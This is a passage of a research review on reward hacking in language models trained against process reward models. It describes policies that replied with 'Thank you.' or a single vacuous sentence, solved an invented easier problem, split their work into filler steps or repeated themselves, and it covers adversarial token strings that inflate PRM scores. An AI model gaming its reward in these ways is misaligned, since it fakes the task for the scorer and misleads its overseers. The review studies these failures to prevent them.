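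After the drop, the policy answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues point out that the PRM scores each step using only the text so far, so it can't take into account that nothing follows "Thank you." The phrase gets a high score because it is harmless as an opening remark. Taking the minimum step score also favours such replies, since a one-step reply has no other step to lower its score, while any step of a real attempt could score badly.

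Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, got nearly the same result with a different PRM and a much smaller policy. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 difficult problems for high-school students. The only reward was the lowest score that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave to any step in a response. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had come to answer every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

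That sentence is a vacuous step. It asserts nothing useful, so a PRM that looks for the first wrong step has no error to flag. Two groups found this behavior independently, so the most likely cause is the combination of using the minimum step score and not checking the answer, rather than a quirk of one PRM. The smaller policy may have started giving up sooner because it could solve hardly any AIME problems. Almost any real attempt would have contained a bad step, so giving up earned more reward from the start.

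### Fluent wrong solutions

Tiwari and colleagues trained the same policy against a second PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, and this time the policy kept writing mathematics. The Skywork PRM estimates the probability that a solution will succeed, and the reward was its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 (above 0.9 in the paper's abstract), while accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3 to 4%, or about one problem in 30. Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed.

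To find out how much of the higher reward came from wording, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rephrase the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, and then scored them again. The solutions were to problems from the 2025 exam, which the policy had not trained on. If the policy had learned better reasoning, the score should have stayed the same.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean PRM score |
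|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

The share of the gain that disappeared with rephrasing is

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

This drop is large for such a mild edit. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions that no policy had optimized, the score from a larger Skywork PRM fell by only 0.02 on average.

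The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing. Tiwari and colleagues call this the content component, but it does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Rephrasing preserves the number and order of steps, the formulas, any checks at the end and every mathematical mistake, and a PRM can overrate all of these. A policy that learned to write longer derivations with a confident final check would keep that part of its reward after rephrasing, whether or not the derivations were right.

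The accuracy figures suggest this is mostly what happened. If the Skywork PRM's scores were accurate probabilities, solutions with an average score of 0.472 would be right nearly half the time, but on the 2024 problems the policy was never right more than about 4% of the time. Even the untrained policy's average score of 0.246 looks several times too high.

The 43% is a rough estimate of the share due to style. Tiwari and colleagues did not test rephrased solutions from the untrained policy for comparison, so rephrasing any attempt at a problem this hard might cause some of the drop. But GPT-4o also writes fluently, and if its phrasing raised the PRM's scores too, style accounts for more than 43%.

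### Answering a different problem

Generative PRMs write a critique before giving a verdict, which might make them harder to exploit. *ScalePRM* first fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to mark each step and the final answer with tags. It then used GRPO to train the policy against generative PRMs with 14 billion parameters, on 17,000 problems with 16 sampled solutions each. The reward was the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict on the solution, with no check against an answer key.

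The reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. The policy had learned to attempt the problem and then add a different one that it could solve. In one example, the task is to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The policy answers 2.5, but the right answer is 204. It then does an unrelated calculation, correctly multiplying a matrix with two entries by −½, and repeats it. The PRM gave the whole response a reward of 1.0. Training with an ORM of the same size also collapsed, but not until about step 400.

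The researchers stopped this with format rules. A solution earned a reward only if it had exactly one answer section and one boxed answer, with no text after the answer. But the rules didn't limit the number of steps. When the researchers based 40% of the reward on the share of steps that the PRM marked correct, the policy began to split its work into smaller steps.

The researchers print two solutions to the same problem about number bases. The policy solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 at training step 270, when some of the steps only explained the notation. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70. The extra steps increase the reward because correct filler raises the share of correct steps. This failure is much milder than the others, since the policy was still solving problems, but this reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

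### A collapse with an answer check in place

Adding a verified outcome reward should help, because replies like "Thank you." can't earn one. PURE includes a run where it helped for a long time and then stopped helping. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the minimum-based reward and a verified outcome reward on a tenth of the problems, and they doubled the weight of the process reward.

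For the first 360 training steps, the policy's wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than its right ones, but this did no visible damage. At step 361, long, highly repetitive responses with a correct final answer first appeared. By step 365, reward and accuracy had dropped sharply. Each step made one update to the policy, so the collapse took at most five updates. Length and repetition kept rising until about step 380.

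The answer check covers only the final answer, so a response can presumably pass by reaching the right number and then repeating itself up to the length limit. The PRM could in principle have penalized the repetition, but its training data contained nothing like it.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that these repetitive correct answers caused the collapse. The timing fits, but the conclusion is less secure because training still collapsed when they gave such responses a reward of 0 instead of 1. They attribute the second collapse to the policy switching to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their measure missed because it looked for identical text. That may be right, but the policy may also have already been breaking down, with repetition among the correct answers as an early symptom.

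### Runs that stayed stable

The PURE runs that combined the minimum-based reward with answer checks on a tenth of the problems did not collapse when the process reward had its normal weight. Gao and colleagues' runs also lasted the full five epochs without collapsing when they capped the step scores or replaced them with the differences between neighbouring steps' scores. All of these runs also used a verified outcome reward.

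Two other stable runs had no answer check. In *ScalePRM*, once the format rules were in place, a policy trained on the PRM's verdict averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on verified answers. To check that the gain was real, the researchers also trained a policy on random rewards, and its accuracy didn't change. But this run is weak evidence about training on step scores, because although the PRM judged each step, the reward depended only on its verdict on the whole solution. That made the reward more like an ORM's, in that the policy had nothing to gain from adding or removing steps as such.

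The other came from Zhang and colleagues, who designed their own reward model. At each step, it estimates the probability $h$ that the solution goes wrong there, given that it had not already, and the step's reward is $\log(1-h)$. This run stayed stable for as long as they report and reached 77.8% on MATH-500, against 76.2% for training on verified answers. The policy also used more phrases like "let's check" and "wait" as its accuracy rose, which it did not do with the ordinary PRM or with PQM.

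Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the logarithm alone explained the result by training on the logarithm of the scores from the ordinary PRM and from PQM. Responses became shorter, instead of longer as before, and the policy stopped checking its work. This is expected, because each extra step now lowers the reward.

Two of their other results don't fit that arithmetic. When they removed the logarithm from their own model, the step rewards became positive, which should favour longer responses, but the responses got shorter. With the logarithm, their model's rewards are never positive, yet the policy's answers did not become very short. The sign of the step rewards gives the policy an incentive, but it isn't enough to predict the outcome of a run.

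### The runs compared

In the table, "some answer checks" means a verified outcome reward on a tenth of the problems.

| Run | Policy | Reward | What the policy wrote | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Sum of step scores, all answers checked | Hundreds of one-word steps | Within 1 epoch |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sum, with or without some answer checks | Plans without calculations | Training step 25 |
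| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Minimum | Empty replies or "Thank you." | Training step 270 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Minimum at double weight, some answer checks | Long, repetitive responses | Training steps 361 to 365 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Minimum, Qwen PRM | One opening sentence | Within 100 training steps |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Last step, Skywork PRM | Elaborate wrong solutions | Gradually |
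| *ScalePRM* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verdict, no format rules | A second, easier problem | 50 to 100 training steps |
| *ScalePRM* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verdict plus share of correct steps | Needlessly small steps | By training step 270 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sum, PRM or PQM | Repeated lines and fragments | Early |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Minimum, some answer checks | Normal solutions | Stable |
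| *ScalePRM* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verdict with format rules | Normal solutions | Stable |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sum of $\log(1-h)$ | Solutions with more self-checking | Stable |

Every policy in the table is a model from Alibaba's Qwen family with between 1.5 and about 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. These runs don't show whether larger models would learn the same tricks faster or solve enough problems legitimately to rely on them less.

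The exact timings are not very reliable, because the papers mostly show one training curve for each setting, without repeats from different random seeds. A run that collapsed at training step 270 might collapse at step 200 or 350 if repeated. The overall pattern is better established, since several groups saw it with different PRMs and algorithms.

Four of the five papers use the run that collapses as the baseline for a remedy they propose, so the researchers had less reason to tune that run carefully. A stronger drift penalty, for example, might have delayed some of the failures, since the coefficient was only 0.001 in PURE, *ScalePRM*, and the runs by Zhang and colleagues. It would probably not have prevented them all, because Gao and colleagues set theirs to 0.1 and their policy still lost more than half of its greedy accuracy within an epoch.

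The runs by Tiwari and colleagues are the hardest to generalize from. Their policy could solve almost none of the AIME problems at the start, so it produced very few correct solutions for training to reinforce. With only 30 problems, one more correct answer raises accuracy by more than three percentage points. The runs show that a policy can push a PRM's score close to its maximum without solving anything, but not that the same PRMs would have failed with a policy that already solved a fair share of its problems. PURE's 7-billion-parameter policy did improve for more than 200 training steps before it stopped doing mathematics.

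## Which kinds of step do process reward models score too highly?

PRMs most reliably overrate steps that contain nothing to mark wrong, such as greetings, plans and repetition. Many also give high scores to real mistakes, especially when the solution still reaches the right answer. PRMs vary a lot in how well they detect false assumptions and solutions to a different problem. Findings conflict on whether they overrate long-winded steps.

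A training run shows only which weakness one policy happened to exploit. Researchers usually isolate a single feature by changing one thing in an existing solution and scoring it again. Nearly all of these tests use mathematics problems and PRMs of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

A score can be too high as a reward even when the PRM has made no mistake. The plan that scored 0.97 in the PURE example contained no error, but it did nothing to solve the problem. In other cases the PRM is wrong. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows a step that requires $x$ to be at least 5 and also at most −5. No number satisfies both conditions, but the PRM gave the step 0.973, and the solution went on to a wrong answer.

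### Openings, plans and restatements

The clearest examples of overrated vacuous steps come from training, where "Thank you." and a one-line promise to solve the problem earned top scores. Some vacuous steps score low, however. Gao and colleagues' PRM gave a high score to "Solve" but low scores to "ready" and "nothing". This PRM had learned to predict success, and those two steps came near the end of a solution that had broken down long before, so their position probably affected their scores more than their wording did.

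There is less evidence that process reward models score plans too highly. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their policy exploited a pattern in high-scoring steps, which discuss the solution instead of carrying it out. The policy's later behaviour fits this conclusion, but the step scores they publish come from one solution. They also point out that some patterns, such as backtracking and checking, can be useful to learn.

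*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to grade a much larger sample, 594,690 steps from PRM800K, as sound or unsound, and compared its grades with the human labels. GPT-5-mini is not a PRM, but developers use prompted models like it to label PRM training data.

The judge was about right on steps that set up the problem or announce a strategy. In the first fifth of each solution, it passed 2.7 percentage points more steps than the human labellers did. On steps that calculate something, it passed 14.6 points fewer. A PRM trained on these grades would learn to favor announcing a calculation over doing one. Late in a solution, the judge's pass rate for restatements was 43.9 points lower than the humans'.

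On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, GPT-5-mini agreed with the human labels only 57.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This may be partly because Murugaboopathy and colleagues counted PRM800K's neutral steps as unsound, while a judge that looks for errors should pass them.

### Eight edits to the same solutions

The most systematic test of this kind is PRM-BiasBench, which Tiwari and colleagues built from the solutions in ProcessBench. GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit to a solution or its question and checked that each edit had worked as intended. The researchers then inspected by hand the pairs whose score changed by more than 0.5. The table shows the average change in score for two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B.

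| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the wording within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

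The first four edits keep the meaning, so the score should stay the same, and it nearly does. The next three make the solution wrong for its question or put something false in it, so the score should fall far. The right score is less obvious when the question is missing, since a reader could still check much of the arithmetic.

ProcessBench also includes solutions that were flawed before they were edited. If some of these already had low scores, those scores had little room to fall, and the averages for the harmful edits would understate how well the PRMs detected those edits.

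Tiwari and colleagues think the results suggest that PRMs may detect fluent reasoning rather than verify it. The small score changes after rewording aren't enough to show this, because a perfect verifier would ignore rewording too. The evidence for it is the harmful edits that a PRM failed to detect.

Stable PRM scores on reworded ordinary solutions are also weak evidence about what happens in training. Ordinary solutions aren't written to score well with the PRM, so their scores have little inflation for rewording to remove. The trained policy's solutions, however, lost much of their gain in score when rephrased.

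### "Therefore" and other signs of confidence

Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions, and report that these strings typically consisted of formatting tokens and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". On eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems that the search had not used, a 100-token string raised the average score given by Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from 0.305 to 0.924.

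The same kind of search had little effect on the larger PRMs. With 100 tokens, the average rose from 0.320 to 0.377 for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and fell from 0.287 to 0.245 for the Qwen model. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that larger size gives some protection. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one pair of Skywork models.

The result shows that the small PRM gives some weight to words that carry no mathematics, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary connective like "Therefore" would raise a bad step's score. A single optimized token raised the small model's average by only 0.03. The 100-token strings were not natural prose, so a policy would have to drift a long way from its starting point to write them.

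It is also unclear whether process reward models score confident checking sentences too highly. Shihab and Afrin's padding tests included fluent verification steps, but those edits also changed the answer, so they don't isolate the effect of a confident tone. GPT-5-mini had the opposite bias, passing verification steps 11.9 points less often than the human labellers did.

Checks are hard to score because they can be true without showing that the earlier work is right. In the baker's problem, the policy could add that 3 bags hold 15 rolls, which is enough for 14. That arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't reveal that 15 rolls, not 14, remained after the sale.

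### Repeated text and longer steps

There is some evidence that repetition can raise a step's score, although a PRM that judges correctness should score a repeat of a correct step about as high as the original. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps without changing their meaning, either by duplicating the text or by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 write a longer version. The same PRM consistently scored the longer versions higher than the originals.

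They then built a correction that subtracts a length penalty and a learned estimate of how much of the score comes from wordiness. In one test, the Qwen PRM chose the best of 16 solutions that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had written for each MATH-500 problem. With the correction, the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 595 to 331 and accuracy rose from 45.0% to 49.0%. Any length penalty would favour shorter solutions, but the rise in accuracy suggests that the PRM had scored the longer ones too highly.

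The two other studies that looked at length found something else.

| Study | What gave the scores | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A trained PRM | The same step, duplicated or rewritten at greater length | Longer versions scored higher |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Two trained 7B PRMs | The same solution, reworded by GPT-4o | Almost no change |
| Murugaboopathy and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, prompted | Different steps of different lengths | The judge underrated steps of over 200 characters by about 30 points |

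*LUCID* did not edit the steps, so length may account for only part of the 30 points. Long steps also tend to come later and to be more complex, and the judge grew stricter through each solution. In the last fifth, it passed 59.9% of steps, while the human labellers passed 92.1%.

The two editing studies are harder to reconcile, because both changed the length and kept the meaning. The edits may have differed in size. Duplicating a step doubles its length, while the example of a wordier step in PRM-BiasBench adds only some explanatory phrases. The scores were also recorded differently. Zheng and colleagues recorded the score of each step, while Tiwari and colleagues recorded one score per solution, using the lowest step score for Qwen and the last step score for Skywork. Neither of those would change if wordiness raised only the scores of the other steps.

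In PRM-BiasBench, adding words and removing words both lowered the score slightly. The drop seems more likely to come from editing in general than from a length bias.

Some PRMs probably give longer steps higher scores, but a given PRM may not. If one does, a policy could raise its reward by writing longer steps without writing more of them. Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step would not remove this incentive, because making that step wordier could raise the minimum.

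### False assumptions and harmless mistakes

For the false-assumption edit, GPT-4o inserted a claim that nothing in the problem supports. The published example is a solution about remainders with an added assumption that two numbers, $a$ and $b$, are both greater than 20. The solution then continues as before. The Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.78 on average and the Skywork PRM's by only 0.15.

Qwen's scores changed by an average of −0.78, but Tiwari and colleagues describe many that fell by 1 and a substantial number that hardly moved. If every score had either fallen by 1 or stayed the same, this average would mean that Qwen missed about 22% of the false assumptions. A caption elsewhere in the paper describes Qwen as the model that misses false assumptions, which contradicts the averages.

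Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and an assumption that the rest of the solution never uses doesn't reduce that chance much. The high score, with only a small drop, could therefore be an accurate estimate. But a policy trained with that score as its reward still loses almost no reward for making unsupported claims.

The same applies to mistakes that don't stop the solution from reaching the correct answer, like the baker's subtraction. Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen team that compared labelling methods, measured how often each PRM found the error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step but a correct final answer. The percentages below weight all 521 solutions equally.

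| PRM | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 56% |
| Qwen team's 7B model trained on human labels | 33% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 18% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 12% |
| Qwen team's 7B model trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 4% |

Even the best 7-billion-parameter PRM missed nearly half of these errors. The team also hand-checked a sample of correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy and found that flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems. A policy training on hard problems will therefore write many solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. PRMs often miss these flaws, and the verified outcome reward won't penalize them because the final answer is correct.

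### Steps that do not fit the question

A solution can be logically sound but answer the wrong question. Researchers can test whether a process reward model scores such solutions too highly by changing the question and keeping the solution the same.

Tiwari and colleagues give contradictory results for swapping the question for an unrelated one. They write that Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch, with most score changes near −0.8, while Qwen mostly fails to detect it. But their table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen (−0.32) than for Skywork (−0.20). The table also gives a standard deviation of 0.25 for Skywork, and with that mean and spread, at most about 15% of the changes could be −0.8 or lower. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish which PRM is better at detecting a swapped question.

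In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on Skywork PRMs and on two reward models from the RLHFlow project. They also checked whether the scores were still good enough to choose among solutions. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four mathematics benchmarks. The two Skywork models chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy, while the RLHFlow PRM chose among eight solutions from a much weaker policy.

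| PRM | Single answer | Real question | No question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| RLHFlow 8B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Removing the question made little difference, and usually did less damage than removing half of the solution's steps. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly score solutions on consistency, and rely less on understanding the problem than people assume.

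These results don't necessarily show a flaw in the PRM. A written solution normally repeats the numbers from the question and makes clear what it is solving for, so a careful person could also find most arithmetic errors without seeing the question. The drop with an unrelated question may occur because every candidate is wrong for the question shown, which leaves the PRM with no good basis for choosing between them.

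Oddly, both groups found that changing numbers in the original question lowered PRM scores more than replacing the question entirely. In PRM-BiasBench, Qwen's scores fell by 0.85 with changed numbers and 0.32 with a different question, while Skywork's fell by 0.45 and 0.20. Xu and colleagues saw the same order with the small Skywork model, most clearly on GSM8K. Perhaps a PRM can detect a specific conflict, such as a solution that uses 3 miles where the question has 8, more easily than a complete mismatch, such as a solution about walking to work paired with a question about the length of a rope.

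A policy can exploit a PRM's failure to compare the solution with the question. The *ScalePRM* policy did this by making up an easier problem and solving that instead, which earned it full marks. That PRM was generative, so the weakness is not limited to models that only output a score.

### Why the scores come out too high

The most basic reason process reward models score some steps too highly is that their training labels may record only whether a step is wrong. With such labels, the surest way to get a good score is to write steps that make no claims.

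A PRM trained on labels that predict success should give an empty step a high score on an easy problem and a low score on a hard one. This may be why Tiwari and colleagues' policy stopped doing mathematics when the Qwen PRM rewarded it but kept writing elaborate solutions for the Skywork PRM. The Qwen PRM gave an opening line a score of nearly 1, whereas a success predictor should give it a low score on AIME problems.

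Correct steps far outnumber incorrect ones in the training data. Even a failed solution usually has several correct steps before its first error. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 7 and labelling stops there, it supplies six positive labels and one negative. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces high scores for plausible wrong steps partly to this imbalance, and reports the problem in both generative PRMs and ones that only output a score.

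Human labellers marked 91.3% of steps as positive in the part of PRM800K that Murugaboopathy and colleagues used. PRMs usually train on a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. When nothing in a step indicates whether it is right, the best prediction under that loss is the overall share of positive labels, here above 0.9. A PRM can therefore learn to give a high score to any step it cannot assess.

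Monte Carlo labelling adds errors of its own, because a positive hard label takes only one success in eight continuations. If the completer recovers from a mistaken step with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that the mistake gets a positive label is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

A mistaken step passes 34% of the time when $p$ is 5%, 57% when it is 10%, and 90% when it is 25%. A completer can recover by correcting the mistake, making a second error that cancels the first, or guessing the answer.

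Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more successful completions before labeling a step correct, with thresholds from one in eight to seven in eight. As the threshold rose, their PRMs got worse at both finding errors and choosing solutions. A strict threshold rejects correct steps on hard problems. If the completer solves a problem only 20% of the time even after a correct step, that step has an 83% chance of passing when one success in eight is enough, but only a 6% chance when four are required. The lenient rule is the better compromise, though it labels some wrong steps as correct.

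In the second-to-last table, the Qwen team's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels found 4% of the errors in solutions with correct answers, while the one trained on human labels found 33%. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, but their training sets differed in the solutions as well as the labels. On the hardest ProcessBench problems, the Math-Shepherd PRM passed 95% of fully correct solutions, so it rarely flagged anything, and its misses were not just cases of flagging the wrong step.

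Several PRMs also score mistakes in the middle of a solution too highly, because they behave partly like ORMs. In more than 40% of the responses that Zhang and colleagues examined, Skywork-PRM-7B and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B each gave its lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer.

PRMs also learn from language models' attempts to solve problems. These attempts contain many arithmetic errors but hardly any replies that consist of "Happy Birthday." or pages of near-identical sentences. Nothing in a PRM's training ensures that it gives low scores to text so unlike its training data. Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that future PRMs should judge the quality of such patterns as well as the correctness of steps.

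Most PRMs also process a response from left to right, so their score for an opening line doesn't depend on whether anything follows it. Cheng and colleagues blame this design for the empty replies in their runs and suggest generative PRMs as a possible remedy. A model that processes the whole response before scoring it can at least detect where the response ends, though the *ScalePRM* run shows that such a model can still miss other problems.

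PRMs may also score some steps too highly because of their style. Song and colleagues propose that annotators, human or automatic, tend to favour certain phrases, step lengths and formats, and that PRMs learn these preferences along with correctness. To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders to split the internal activity of PRMs into many separate features. They looked for features whose activity differed between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps, then averaged out the influence of those features on the score.

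This lowered the scores of the overrated steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed the rest. Doing the same to randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the selected features do contribute to overrating, but not by much. A drop of 0.04 would leave the step with the impossible condition on $x$ at about 0.93. The statistical difference used to select the features also doesn't establish that they represent style rather than, say, a type of algebra that the PRM can't check.

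## Does a good benchmark score show that a process reward model is safe to train against?

No, a good benchmark score shows only that a PRM judges ordinary solutions well, and a policy in training may soon stop writing them. PRMs with almost equal benchmark scores have led to opposite results in training. A short training run against the PRM is a better test, although a PRM can pass it and still fail later.

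### What the usual tests measure

Developers mostly judge PRMs by best-of-n selection, ProcessBench and *PRMBench* (2025), none of which involves training a policy. *SPRM* (November 2026) uses all three.

In best-of-n selection, the score is the share of the PRM's picks that have the right final answer. Picking the baker's solution with the subtraction error counts as a success, because the answer is still 3. When Cheng and colleagues had their own PRM, PURE-PRM-7B, choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, 62.6% of its choices were correct. A majority vote was correct 57.4% of the time, and a single solution 42.4%.

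With fewer candidates and a stronger policy, this test barely distinguishes PRMs. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, ten PRMs each chose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The chosen solutions' average accuracy on three benchmarks ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%, while a perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%.

ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can find the first error in a solution. According to *ScalePRM*, it contains 3,400 solutions by 12 models, labeled by human experts. For the baker's solution, the correct answer is step 2. The score, called F1, is $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the accuracy on flawed solutions and $b$ is the accuracy on correct ones. A PRM that never flags an error scores 0, and one with 40% accuracy on flawed solutions and 95% on correct ones scores about 56%.

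PURE-PRM-7B scored 57.5, but other models have since scored much higher. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) lists 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter version. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two general reasoning models not trained on step labels, scored 83.7 and 83.5. Newer general models probably score higher still.

PRMBench covers more specific kinds of error. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. The examples in this table are illustrative.

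| Group | What the PRM should notice | Example from the baker's problem | PURE-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Redundant steps, circular logic | A step repeats that four trays make 24 rolls | 52.2 |
| Soundness | False or inconsistent steps | A later step uses 26 rolls instead of 24 | 70.2 |
| Sensitivity | Missing conditions, misleading details | The solution ignores the 9 rolls already sold | 75.8 |

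Of the three groups, simplicity is closest to what goes wrong in training, and it was the weakest group for four of the five PRMs that Cheng and colleagues list. The overall score does not show this weakness. PURE-PRM-7B scored 65.3 overall, third among open PRMs at the time. That score may be inflated, because PRMBench's makers built it from PRM800K, the dataset on which PURE-PRM-7B was trained. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison for this reason.

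### Why training exposes errors that benchmarks miss

PURE-PRM-7B did well on all three tests, but every policy that Cheng and colleagues trained on its scores alone ended up reward hacking. One reason is that a benchmark is a fixed sample, while training keeps producing new text and reinforces whatever scores well.

Suppose a PRM gives a near-perfect score to one kind of worthless reply, which the policy writes once in 10,000 solutions. A benchmark of 3,400 solutions from that policy has a 71% chance of containing no such reply, and a single one would barely change the benchmark score. A PURE run samples 512 solutions per training step, so about five of these replies will appear in the first 100 steps. Each scores higher than most real attempts at the same problem, so the update makes the policy more likely to write them.

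A PRM that approves a worthless reply is correct under ProcessBench's rule if the reply contains no wrong step, as with "Thank you."

Benchmarks also don't test much of the information that training uses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix* that there is a right answer for where the first error occurs, but usually not for the exact score of a step. To find errors with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, they treated the first step scoring below 0.8 as wrong, because that threshold worked best on ProcessBench. Steps scoring 0.81 and 0.99 both pass, but a policy trained on the raw scores receives 0.18 more reward for the second, and ProcessBench provides no evidence that this difference is meaningful.

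Liu and colleagues therefore used the PRM in training only to locate the first error in wrong solutions, and rewarded text before it. On three Qwen3 policies with 4 or 8 billion parameters, average accuracy was 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points higher than with verified answers alone. Mixing the average raw step score into the reward instead made it 1.4 to 3.1 points lower. So the skill that ProcessBench measures, finding the first error, can be useful in training if the reward relies on it rather than on raw scores. But when they rewarded everything before the first error, the policy still exploited the reward by splitting its work into smaller steps, which moved more text ahead of the error. They had to stop rewarding the last part of the correct text.

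Deliberate attacks test a PRM harder than a benchmark does, but they can also miss weaknesses that a policy can exploit. The token search by Tiwari and colleagues barely affected Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, yet the same PRM gave their policy a perfect reward for a single sentence with no content.

Testing many kinds of attack doesn't rule out a serious one either. Shihab and Afrin simulated searching 576 kinds of attack and repairing each one found. After 96% were repaired, the worst remaining attack was still 62% as severe as the worst original one.

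### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of training?

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* provides the most direct evidence on PRMs. It compares two PRMs trained from the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, and the other learned only from the original model's own estimates of where the first error was. In best-of-8 selection they scored 60.0% and 60.1%.

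The researchers then used each PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PURE's minimum-based reward and no answer checks. Training collapsed in under 50 steps with the PRM trained on human labels. With the other PRM, training finished without any sign of reward hacking, and the policy averaged 54.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a policy trained on verified answers.

The PRM trained without labels averages only about 48 on ProcessBench. PURE-PRM-7B scores almost 10 points higher, but the same policy had hacked it by step 270 in nearly the same setup. Size may explain part of this, since PURE-PRM-7B is half as large. Training without labels doesn't make a PRM safe in general, because policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B hacked both 14-billion-parameter PRMs before training ended. The researchers haven't fully explained the difference.

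*ScalePRM* compares two generative PRMs trained on the same solutions. One gave only verdicts and scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while the other wrote an explanation before each verdict and scored 65.7. When used as rewards for the same policy, the verdict-only PRM led to 44.1% average accuracy and the explaining PRM led to 47.4%. The PRM with the lower ProcessBench score was better to train against, but the two scores are close, so this mainly suggests that a small lead on ProcessBench is weak evidence of a better reward.

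Researchers have studied the question more for reward models that score whole responses, often in chat. Their results are mixed:

- *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.
- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top models on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark.
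- *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher accuracy on its hard comparisons, where style is misleading, produced policies with less bias towards style.
- *RewardBench 2* (2025) concluded that high accuracy is necessary for good training results but not sufficient. It considers benchmark scores a better guide for best-of-n selection.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) similarly concludes from the developers' experience that a reward model's scores on current benchmarks do not accurately predict how well policies trained on it perform.

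The *RM-Bench* result is the most encouraging, perhaps because the benchmark and the check on the trained policy tested for the same weakness. A benchmark may predict the failures it was designed to detect. If so, a PRM benchmark would need to include empty replies, plans without calculations and long repetitions, which are rare in ordinary solutions.

### What to watch during a run

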